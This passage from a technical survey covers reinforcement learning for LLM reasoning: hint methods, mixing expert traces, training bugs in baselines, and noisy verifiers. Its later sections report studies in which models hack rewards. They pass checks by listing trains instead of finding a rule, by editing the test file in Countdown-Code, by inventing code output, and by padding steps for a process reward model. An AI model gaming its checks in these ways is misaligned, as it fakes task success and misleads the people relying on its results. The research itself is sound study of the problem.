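HiLL, the method in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, trains a second model to write better hints instead of correcting the update. When all eight of the reasoning model's attempts at a problem fail, the hint writer reads the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The reasoning model makes eight attempts with each hint and learns from the group whose hint gets the highest score. The hint writer learns from the scores of all four hints.

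The score is the product of two factors. The first is the chance that a group of attempts with the hint has mixed results. The second falls as *hint reliance* rises. For a correct guided rollout, reliance is the logarithm of its probability with the hint minus the logarithm of its probability without it. Averaged over correct guided rollouts, it equals

ρ = log(pₕ / p) + D,

where pₕ and p are the success rates with and without the hint. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the correct rollouts with the hint differ from those without it. In the importance-weight example, the first hint has a reliance of 8.5, of which 6.2 comes from the higher success rate and 2.3 from D. For the better hint, D is zero.

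Since D can't be negative, p is at least pₕ · e^(−ρ). This bound describes the model before the update and doesn't predict how much p will rise afterwards, although the paper presents it as a guarantee of transfer. If a hint raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50%, its reliance is at least 6.2, however good the hint is. Penalising reliance directly would therefore discourage the hints that help most with hard problems.

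In practice, HiLL divides reliance by the length of the rollout. In a 1,000-token rollout, a reliance of 6.2 becomes 0.006, which lowers the score by only 2%. This avoids the difficulty, but the bound no longer applies to the per-token value HiLL uses.

The developers tested HiLL with and without the reliance penalty, and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
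|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 44.2% |

The penalty helped on both models, and reliance stayed low with it but climbed steadily without it. The gains are modest given that the method's training steps took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as GRPO's. The reported scores come from the checkpoint with the best average accuracy, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

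The penalty also made the hints shorter and more abstract. For a geometry problem about a moving line segment, HiLL's hint was to express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. Without the penalty, the hint writer set up the coordinates and equations in 108 words. The model solved the problem in 13% of attempts with the short hint and 38% with the long one.

But low reliance doesn't guarantee a useful hint. For a problem about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, HiLL's hint described the result as "just above 25", and the correct answer is 25. HiLL is supposed to reject hints that leak the answer, but this one evidently passed. A hint like this may change the probabilities of only a few tokens near the end of a solution, so a measure averaged over the whole rollout would barely change.

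## Mixing expert solutions into reinforcement learning

A hint is part of the model's input, so the update trains only what the model generates after it. An expert trace, a full worked solution by a person or a stronger model, can instead serve as a training target, so the update makes the expert's words more likely. The model then doesn't have to find a correct solution itself, but it learns from text it would almost never have generated. Researchers call such data off-policy and the model's own rollouts on-policy.

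The simplest way to train on traces is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of every token in a trace, given the tokens before it. Developers usually fine-tune a model first and then switch to reinforcement learning. Since 2025, several groups have tried to do both at once.

### How LUFFY uses a trace

LUFFY, the method that Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, works as follows:

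1. For each problem, the model writes seven rollouts. LUFFY adds one stored trace by DeepSeek-R1 with a correct final answer.
2. The verifier marks the rollouts, and the trace gets a reward of 1.
3. LUFFY subtracts the mean of all eight rewards from each reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.
4. The update treats the rollouts much as GRPO does, but weights each token of the trace according to how likely the model finds it.

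If all seven rollouts fail, the mean is 1/8, so the trace gets an advantage of +7/8 and each failure gets −1/8. This group produces an update, whereas a group of eight failed rollouts would not. If c of the seven rollouts succeed, the trace's advantage is (7 − c)/8. It drops to 3/8 with four successes and to zero with seven, so the model imitates the trace less as it learns to solve the problem.

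The weights in the fourth step come from importance sampling, which normally divides the model's probability for each token by R1's. A stored dataset doesn't contain R1's probabilities, and R1 splits text into different tokens, so Yan and colleagues set R1's probability to 1. The weight is then the model's own probability, π. This makes the gradient on the token's logit proportional to π(1 − π), which is close to zero for unlikely tokens, including those in steps the model hasn't learned. In practice, the model quickly reinforced the parts of the traces it already found likely, and its output became less varied.

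LUFFY's "policy shaping", which leaves the verifier's marks unchanged, replaces π with π/(π + 0.1). The table compares the resulting push on a token, before multiplication by the advantage:

| Model's probability for the expert's token | Fine-tuning | Mixing without shaping | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
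| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

LUFFY gives the largest updates to tokens with a probability of about 8%. It multiplies the updates for very unlikely tokens by nearly ten, but they still shrink towards zero as the probability does. Fine-tuning, by contrast, gives very unlikely tokens the largest updates. LUFFY is therefore best suited to teaching steps the model already generates occasionally, but is slow to teach completely unfamiliar ones.

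Yan and colleagues prove that training with importance weights converges, meaning that the gradient eventually becomes small. This guarantees little on hard problems, because the gradient is also small for a model that fails every attempt. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* that setting R1's probability to 1 also biases the update. Setting the probability this way would be justified only if the traces covered all possible solutions evenly.

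### LUFFY's results in 2025

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 problems and reported these average scores:

| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three science and general-knowledge benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

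Adding the trace to the groups without policy shaping gave an average of 44.4% in mathematics, slightly below reinforcement learning alone. Shaping raised this to 47.8%, and also removing the limit on how far the model's own rollouts can move the model raised it to 50.1%. The same two changes didn't help when the groups had no traces.

The experiment closest to the case of all-failed groups used Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model in mathematics. On a harder set of problems, its reward fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY. So expert solutions can keep a model learning when its own attempts all fail. The benchmark gains were smaller. After training on an easier set, Llama averaged 13.2% with LUFFY and 9.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

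Yan and colleagues used BLEU, a score for overlapping phrases, to measure how closely the Qwen models' solutions matched R1's wording. Fine-tuning scored 57.5, LUFFY 44.8 and reinforcement learning alone 8.8. By this measure, a model trained with LUFFY writes much more like a fine-tuned model than like one that learned only from its own attempts, although Yan and colleagues describe LUFFY as selective in what it imitates.

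### Deciding when to imitate

LUFFY puts a trace into every group. Other methods differ mainly in when they use one.

HPT, by Lv and colleagues, switches between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning depending on how many rollouts succeed. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026), an audit of these methods, describes the rule as fine-tuning on the trace if every rollout fails and using GRPO otherwise. Lv and colleagues report that, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HPT scored seven points higher than their strongest baseline on AIME 2024.

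*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReLIFT, which instead alternates between GRPO and fine-tuning. During GRPO, it puts every problem with no correct rollout into a buffer, together with a trace that reaches the right answer. When the buffer holds enough problems for a batch, ReLIFT takes one fine-tuning step on them and returns to GRPO. Fine-tuning is therefore frequent at first and becomes rarer as the model improves.

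According to Limozin and colleagues, SRFT adds a fine-tuning loss to the reinforcement learning loss in every batch and balances the two using the model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about the next token. CHORD also combines the two in a single loss, with an overall weight that changes during training and a separate weight for each token based on the model's uncertainty.

Ma and colleagues chose their rule after comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on 1,000 validation questions. Reinforcement learning did better on questions the starting model solved in at least three of eight attempts, while fine-tuning did better on questions it failed all eight times. Fine-tuning also made the model fail some questions it had previously solved. These results support using expert traces only on problems the model fails in every attempt.

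ReLIFT averaged 52.6% across five mathematics benchmarks and one general benchmark, compared with 50.9% for LUFFY and 46.9% for reinforcement learning alone. It used about 8,600 traces, while LUFFY had access to 46,000. Results were worse when Ma and colleagues fine-tuned at fixed intervals or filled the buffer with problems the model could already solve.

They also tried following every reinforcement learning step with a fine-tuning step on the same problems, and the model soon collapsed. They suspect that the two objectives conflict. Lv and colleagues argue that there is no intrinsic conflict, because both kinds of update follow from one objective, the expected reward minus a penalty for assigning low probability to expert solutions. But two goals added together can still pull the parameters in different directions. Their derivation shows that one can train on both together, but not that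 this is better than training on one after the other.

### The software errors behind the baselines

By 2026, several papers had reported that mixing expert solutions into reinforcement learning works better than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues showed that many of these papers had compared mixing with fine-tuned models weakened by software bugs.

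The more serious error was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software splits a batch into smaller parts, computes a gradient for each and adds them up. Developers can save more memory by running the optimizer, which uses the sum to update the model, on the computer's main processor. When they did, DeepSpeed passed the optimizer only the gradient of the first part. If the software split a batch of 64 examples into eight parts, the model learned from only eight of the examples. The error entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 and affected several programs built on it, including OpenRLHF, which Yan and colleagues used for fine-tuning, and Llama-Factory, which Ma and colleagues used.

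The second error was that OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory averaged the loss within each part of a batch and then averaged those averages. If one part contains 1,000 tokens and another 4,000, each token in the shorter part counts four times as much as one in the longer part.

Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each combination of fixes, three times each, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and one general one:

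| Software | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both errors | 48.3% |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1% |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4% |
| Both fixed | 54.0% |
| verl, a separate implementation | 53.8% |

The agreement between the last two rows is strong evidence that the errors explain the gap. DeepSpeed's maintainers have also accepted the fix.

The optimizer error affected only baseline scores, because LUFFY and the other mixed methods run on verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. SRFT's fine-tuning baseline had a different problem, a learning rate a tenth of the one used for LUFFY and ReLIFT. When Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned with SRFT's settings, the average fell from 53.8% to 48.3%.

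### The corrected comparison

For the main comparison, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on R1's traces for the same 46,000 problems and then ran GRPO for 500 steps. The table also includes Prefix-RFT, which takes the opening of an expert solution, lets the model finish it and trains on the combined text:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three other benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B, five mathematics benchmarks |
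|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 52.2% | 52.4% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 57.0% | 59.9% | 43.7% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% | 14.4% |
| ReLIFT | 48.8% | 56.2% | 15.6% |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8% | 58.4% | 17.0% |
| HPT | 52.7% | 59.0% | 21.5% |
| SRFT | 53.2% | 62.5% | 16.2% |

The ReLIFT scores and LUFFY's Llama score come from single runs by Limozin and colleagues, and the other mixed-method scores are the published ones. Using the published Qwen result favors LUFFY, because Limozin and colleagues got a mathematics average of only 46.3% when they tried to reproduce that result.

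The gap is widest for Llama, which was initially weak at mathematics. After fine-tuning, it started reinforcement learning with a training reward of about 60%, whereas its reward never exceeded 30% with LUFFY or ReLIFT. In LUFFY, seven of the eight solutions in each group are still the model's own attempts, which almost always fail at first. Fine-tuning trains the model on thousands of worked solutions before it has to produce one. The high starting reward probably also reflects memorization, since the model had been trained on a solution to each problem three times, but memorization can't explain the scores on new problems.

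The audit used a prompt for LUFFY that Yan and colleagues had avoided with Llama because the model couldn't follow it. That prompt may have lowered LUFFY's score, but it doesn't explain the low published scores of Prefix-RFT, HPT and SRFT, which used a simpler prompt.

The audit's efficiency claim applies to a shorter version with only 50 steps of GRPO and a higher learning rate. This version scored 55.6% in mathematics with Qwen, using about 55% of LUFFY's compute and 41% of ReLIFT's, which is enough to support the claim. The full version, with 500 steps, scored 57.0% but needs roughly twice as much compute as LUFFY by the same method of counting.

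### Which claims survive

The claim that mixing beats fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning doesn't hold for these two models and this dataset, and neither does the claim that LUFFY has a large advantage outside mathematics. Yan and colleagues had attributed the two-stage method's poor scores outside mathematics to rigid imitation, but it averaged 59.9% there in the audit, compared with 44.8% in their experiment. SRFT still has the highest published score outside mathematics.

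The optimizer error didn't affect the comparisons with reinforcement learning alone, so LUFFY's 50.1% against 45.5% still stands, though the failed reproduction makes the size of the gain uncertain. The error also didn't affect the experiment in which Llama learned from the harder problems only when trained with LUFFY. A trace does give the model something to learn from when every attempt in a group fails, but fine-tuning on the same traces before reinforcement learning seems to be a better use of them.

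It is still unclear whether ReLIFT uses traces more efficiently than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The audit's fine-tuning used all 46,000 traces, more than five times as many as ReLIFT. Ma and colleagues did test fine-tuning on 8,640 traces followed by GRPO, which scored 50.8% compared with ReLIFT's 52.6%, but they probably ran the fine-tuning on the faulty software. They haven't released their configuration, so Limozin and colleagues couldn't confirm this. The HPT paper doesn't describe its fine-tuning setup in detail either.

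Limozin and colleagues leave open whether a mixed method could also improve a model that has already had proper fine-tuning. They trained only on mathematics problems, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and their benchmarks don't measure what happens to the problems on which every attempt failed.

### Human solutions as targets

All these experiments used traces from R1. Qu and colleagues tried human-written solutions to the 256 hard problems in the POPE experiments, with much worse results:

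| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuning on a human prefix with the model's own correct ending | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |

Fine-tuning on full solutions raised success on the hard problems slightly above the starting level, but success stayed far below the 13.6% reached with reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's AIME score by 14 points. Qu and colleagues also tried LUFFY with the same kind of human solutions, but couldn't get it to train stably, so they report no score.

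The fine-tuning comparison may be uneven because the table may show results from fine-tuning alone. The POPE paper introduces both fine-tuned versions as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but an appendix discusses the second stage as a separate experiment. According to the appendix, adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on the prefix version made virtually no more hard problems solvable than reinforcement learning alone.

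Qu and colleagues attribute this to how varied the model's output is. Fine-tuning for many passes makes the model memorise the solutions, so its later attempts are nearly identical. If training stops early, the model doesn't write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

They fine-tuned with TRL, which can inherit the DeepSpeed error, and don't say whether they used the affected configuration. The error seems unlikely to account for the whole result, because it made fine-tuning less effective in the audit, whereas here fine-tuning made the model much worse at AIME than it was before training.

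### Why the source of a trace matters

R1's traces include the search for a solution, with its false starts and checks, while a human solution usually presents only the finished argument. A model trained to copy human solutions learns to state the key idea without the work that led to it, which is little help on a new problem. Fine-tuning also makes the largest updates on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and in text written in a style unlike the model's own, many of these tokens reflect wording and notation.

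The starting models differed as well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote short solutions before training and had a lot to gain from R1's longer reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Instruct already reasoned at length, so terse human solutions could disrupt that skill. The audit also used 46,000 solutions, while the POPE experiments used 256. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but no experiment here separates the effects of style, starting model and quantity.

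Style can't be the whole explanation, because the model's AIME score also fell by ten points in the prefix version, where it had written the ending of every solution itself. Repeated training on a few hundred texts may narrow a model's output regardless of who wrote them.

Traces in the right style are hard to get for the problems that need them most. To build the dataset used for LUFFY and the audit, Yan and colleagues started with 94,000 problems and removed those for which R1's trace was wrong or longer than 8,192 tokens. About half remained, and the removed problems probably include many of the hardest. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that ReLIFT, as tested, transfers skill from a stronger model, and they leave human-written traces to future work. Qu and colleagues think it would be prohibitively expensive to have people write the kind of reasoning these models produce.

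Using human solutions as hints avoids the style problem, because the model writes its own reasoning. PrefixRL, which cuts its hints from correct rollouts, also did better than LUFFY in its developers' tests. But a hint helps only if the model can understand it. Qu and colleagues expect that on still harder problems, where the model lacks the necessary knowledge, developers may have to use solutions as targets.

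## Wrong rewards when true successes are rare

All these remedies rely on the verifier to recognise a correct rollout, and verifiers make mistakes. A test suite can miss a bug, and a language model acting as judge can accept a wrong answer because it sounds confident. A few such mistakes make little difference on problems the model often solves, but they can account for most of the rewards on problems it almost never solves.

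### How a small error rate becomes a large share

Suppose the verifier accepts every correct rollout and a fraction f of the incorrect ones. The share of rewards that go to incorrect rollouts is then

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

If the success rate p is 0.1% and the verifier accepts a fraction f = 0.5% of failures, 100,000 rollouts produce 100 true successes and about 500 false ones, so about 83% of the rewards are false. If a hint raises p to 30% and f stays the same, there are 30,000 true successes and 350 false ones, so only about 1% of the rewards are false.

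| Wrong rollouts accepted (f) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 83% | 33% | 4% | 1% |
| 5% | 98% | 83% | 31% | 10% |

But f may change when the developer adds a hint, because it depends on the kind of wrong rollouts the model writes as well as on the verifier. For example, a judge may be more lenient with a wrong solution that has a correct opening. If f rises to 10% with the hint, 19% of the rewards are false. Even if the verifier accepted everything, the share would be 70%, still below the 83% without the hint. However, the number of false rewards can rise even when their share falls. An f of 10% with the hint produces 7,000 false rewards per 100,000 rollouts, compared with 500 without the hint.

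### Which remedies magnify the problem

Sampling until a rollout passes tends to stop at a false success. In the example without a hint, the first accepted rollout comes after 167 attempts on average, while the first correct one takes 1,000. On a problem the model can't solve at all, 300 attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one false success. The risk is smaller for GDEPO, which searches for Lean proofs, because Lean's checker almost never accepts an invalid proof.

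Dynamic sampling puts more false rewards into each update, though the share of rewards that are false stays the same. In the example, only 4.7% of groups of eight contain an accepted rollout. If every training problem were like this, keeping only mixed groups would put about 21 times as many successes, both false and true, into each batch.

Giving rare successes more weight does raise the false share. Suppose half the problems have a success rate of 0.1% and half have 30%, with f at 0.5% for both. In very large groups, the positive advantages divide as follows:

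| Weighting | Share of positive advantage that goes to wrong rollouts |
|---|---|
| No division (Dr. GRPO) | 3% |
| Division by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 13% |
| pass@k with k = 8 | 22% |
| Division by the mean (MaxRL) | 49% |

Easier problems and effective hints reduce the share of false rewards by raising the true success rate. CERO and DEPO reduce it by using fewer rollouts on problems the model rarely solves. LUFFY adds an expert trace to every group. If that trace is sound, only about 3% of the rewards are false with seven rollouts at p = 0.1%.

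### Random errors and repeated ones

Training can still work when 83% of the rewards are false. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a verifier that accepts each correct rollout with probability t and each incorrect one with probability f, regardless of what else the rollout contains. If p is the probability that a rollout is correct, the average reward is f + (t − f)p, so its gradient is (t − f)∇p. In the example, t − f is 0.995, so the average update is almost the same as with a perfect verifier. The false rewards go to a different wrong rollout each time, and their effects cancel out on average.

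Rad and colleagues show that GRPO also moves towards correct solutions whenever they are more likely to be rewarded than wrong ones, and away from them when they are less likely. Random errors still slow learning, especially on hard problems. By their formula, rewarding 0.5% of wrong solutions slows learning by about 60% on a problem with a success rate of 0.1%, but by less than 1% on one with a success rate of 30%.

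Suppose instead that the false rewards all go to one trick, which the model uses in 0.5% of its rollouts and the verifier always accepts. The trick occurs five times as often as a correct solution, so in a simple model with one adjustable score for each kind of rollout, training raises the trick's score five times as fast as the correct solution's. The gap then widens as the trick becomes more common. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of one such trick, in which model judges accepted 35–67% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

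### What happened in training

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems and flipped the verifier's marks at random. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Wrong rollouts accepted | Correct rollouts rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
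| 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The turning point is where the theory predicts. Accepting wrong rollouts did slightly more harm than rejecting correct ones, although t − f was 0.3 in both cases. The formula accounts for this difference, since it predicts that at the starting accuracy the model learns more than twice as fast with false rejections as with false acceptances. The theory also predicts that training with noisy rewards eventually catches up with training with clean rewards, but Rad and colleagues acknowledge that two passes through the data were too few to test this.

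In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming problems, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. When they corrupted up to 20% of the groups, the average score stayed within one point of clean training, and at 30% it was about two points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

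This result has little bearing on rare successes, because the noise reversed the marks of a whole group at once. If eight properly formatted programs fail every test, reversing the marks gives all eight full marks, so the advantages are still zero and there is no lone false success. Plesner and colleagues also tried reversing the marks of 10% of rollouts independently, which would create at least one false success in 57% of all-failed groups of eight. With this noise, Qwen3-8B finished two points below clean training and another model five points below, though these figures come from only one or two noisy runs per model.

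Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 87%, compared with 90% for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70% and then fell to 65% while the judge's reward kept rising. This looks like reward hacking, although they didn't identify a particular trick.

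In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and deliberately built errors into the verifier. Moderate random noise and the rejection of correct answers in a particular format only delayed learning. When the verifier accepted nearly correct answers, progress stalled, and by about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave.

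The verifier also accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly and put the word at the start, but their accuracy levelled off too early. When it was "python", they wrote code and made up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy could still collapse when the verifier accepted very few wrong rollouts at first, so a low error rate before training does not rule out collapse.

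Cai and colleagues try to correct for the verifier's known error rates. One of their two methods replaces each mark r with (r − f) / (t − f), where f is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts and t is the share of correct answers it accepts. This makes the average reward right if the errors are random. They report that both methods nearly restored the results of clean training. But with f = 0.5% and no false rejections, the formula gives an accepted rollout 1 and a rejected one −0.005. A false success therefore keeps its full reward, which is offset only by the small penalties on many similar rollouts that the verifier rejects. If the verifier accepts the same trick every time, there are no such penalties to offset the reward.

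### Why the studies disagree

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) suggests that the results depend on how many problems share an error. Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

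Before training, about 13% of the rewards were false. When every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97%. When all the problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, 16% of the rewards were false and accuracy was 84%. However, one of the ten runs had collapsed, and in the median run 11% of the rewards were false. The effect was much stronger with GRPO and groups of eight, where sharing one wrong answer raised the share of false rewards by 66 percentage points.

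This happens because all the problems train the same model parameters. Training on a problem where a wrong answer is accepted makes the model more likely to give that answer on every problem, while training on one where it is rejected makes the model less likely to. When each problem had its own copy of the model, sharing an error no longer had an effect.

In a simplified version of the theory, training on other problems reinforces a wrong answer if the fraction of times it is accepted when the model gives it is higher than the overall pass rate. An error accepted 10% of the time would therefore be reinforced at a pass rate of 5% but not at 60%. If this holds for language models, training only on hard problems removes some of the protection against reinforcing errors that easier problems provide.

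Li and colleagues also compared two ways of repairing a verifier, each removing the same number of errors. Removing the shared error led to accuracy 8 points higher than removing the scattered ones, and the gap grew to 38 points with a larger learning rate. A KL penalty could not replace repairs. When each problem had its own error, a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 98% to 82% because it also kept training from suppressing the false answers.

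This could explain much of the disagreement. Random noise doesn't favour any particular wrong answer, whereas the word "python" works on every problem. But Li and colleagues planted the errors in a model with about 100,000 parameters that gave two-digit answers, and they present the explanation as a hypothesis.

### Shortcuts on harder tasks

A shortcut can work equally well on easy and hard tasks, while genuine solutions become rarer as tasks get harder. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested this with puzzles in which a model must find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west. The rule might be that eastbound trains carry a red car. The verifier checks only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a model can also pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one. To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and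 check the same answer again, since only a real rule still works after the renaming.

The models tested took a total of 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, from none at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. The GPT-4 models and others trained without verifiable rewards took no shortcuts, but they differ from the GPT-5 models in many other ways.

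Helff and colleagues provide better evidence of the cause by training two copies of the same model with different verifiers. With the original verifier, the gap between the pass rates on the first and second checks grew during training. With a verifier that renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero. Both verifiers gave pass/fail rewards, so an outcome reward alone doesn't prevent hacking.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how expert traces can introduce shortcuts into training data. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the file that tests its answer. OpenAI's o4-mini, which supplied about 16,000 traces, sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues kept only traces that passed the tests, as developers usually do, and 1.2% of these involved cheating.

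Two of eight models learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning alone. The other six were then fine-tuned on traces that included cheating before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated after fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning raised its cheating rate to 96%. Llama-3.1-8B still didn't learn to cheat. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cheating traces from the effect of fine-tuning in general. In another test, however, three smaller models started cheating later when 5% of their traces were cheats than when 10% or 20% were.

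The overall figure of 1.2% may understate the risk for methods such as ReLIFT, which use traces only for problems the model fails. If the teacher mostly cheats when it is stuck, its cheating will be concentrated on the hardest problems.

### Problems on which every reward is false

If a problem is impossible or its reference answer is wrong, p is zero, so every reward is false however careful the verifier is. A mislabelled problem can also produce far more updates than a hard one. If the wrong reference answer is a mistake the model makes 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight contain an apparent success, compared with 0.8% for a correctly labelled problem with a success rate of 0.1%. The mislabelled problem therefore produces about 70 times as many updates, and dynamic sampling keeps them all.

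*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested training sets in which every label was wrong. When the labels were the model's own wrong answers, the model earned about 2.5 times as much reward as it did with correct labels, but its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower. When the labels were random, accuracy fell below where it was before training. Random labels should rarely match a rollout, so this suggests that even occasional false successes can seriously harm accuracy when there are no true ones.

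An earlier study had found much smaller losses with supposedly wrong labels, but at least 16% of those labels turned out to be correct. With half the labels wrong, DAPO and several other algorithms did about as well as ordinary GRPO and more than three points worse than GRPO with clean data. One of these algorithms was Cai and colleagues' second correction, which assumes that errors don't depend on the problem.

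None of these experiments isolates the effect of impossible problems, but the case for removing them is that they can't produce a true success, and they give a model that has learned to cheat more chances to practise cheating. They are hard to recognise, because a model can also fail a solvable problem hundreds of times. A developer who removes every unsolved problem loses the ones that hints or easier practice might have made solvable.

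Correcting labels avoids this loss. *Noisy Data* reports errors in 372 of 600 sampled database questions. One person proposed each correction and another checked it. Across five models, training on the corrected questions gave accuracy 5 to 12 points higher than training on the originals.

If checking every problem is impractical, a developer can check the few rollouts that pass. In the opening example, six rollouts in 1,000 pass. A second check that accepts every correct rollout and 5% of the false successes would reduce the share of false successes among accepted rollouts from 83% to 20%. The second check, such as renaming the trains, has to make different mistakes from the first, or the same trick will pass both.

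## Whether hints invite less reward hacking than dense rewards

The argument that hints carry less risk of reward hacking than shaping terms has three premises:

1. Reward hacking exploits a gap between the reward and its purpose.
2. A shaping term opens a new gap.
3. A hint leaves the reward unchanged, so it opens no new gap.

A gap leads to hacking only if the model finds the exploit while sampling. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, add that hacking occurs when the exploit is easier than the task. On problems a model almost never solves, nearly any exploit is easier. Both hints and shaping terms are meant for such problems, so a gap that would do little harm on easier problems can do a lot of harm here.

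The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) asserts that every added reward component, such as a shaping term, gives the model something new to exploit. How often models exploit a shaping term depends on what kind it is.

### Exploited step scores

Step scores usually come from a process reward model, which is a second model trained to judge each step of a solution. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, built one with 14 billion parameters and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One of the rewards they tried was

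0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

where k is the number of steps the judge accepts, n is the total number of steps, and y is 1 if the judge accepts the solution as a whole and 0 otherwise. A rejected solution with four good steps out of five earns 0.32. Adding 15 trivial but correct steps raises this to 0.38, although the solution is no closer to being right. A rejected solution written as one acceptable step earns 0.40.

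Rahman and colleagues report that the model exploited the reward in both ways, by inflating the number of steps and by collapsing solutions into a single step. It also learned to append extra solutions to its answer. Their formulas now give zero reward to a response that continues after the final answer.

*VeriGate* (2026) describes a model trained with a process score instead of the outcome reward. In the paper's example, the response is neatly divided into steps and gets a high score, but it contains a basic reasoning error and ends with the wrong answer. This fits a finding cited in *Reward Under Attack* (2026) that process reward models often rely on superficial signs of consistency rather than checking whether one step follows from another.

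*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because its developers had observed that such models are susceptible to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates training. The paper applies this reasoning both to models that judge only the final result and to those that judge each step, so its objection is to learned reward models rather than to dense rewards in general.

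DeepSeek did use other rewards. R1-Zero, the version trained without worked examples, received a format reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags, weighted equally with the reward for a correct answer. R1 also received a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made its reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its performance. For general tasks such as writing, DeepSeek used learned reward models. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

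### Partial credit, format and length

Partial credit for the fraction of tests a program passes doesn't need a learned judge, but it can still reward the wrong thing. If six of ten tests expect the answer "no", a program that always prints "no" earns 0.6, while a serious attempt with a small bug might fail every test and earn nothing.

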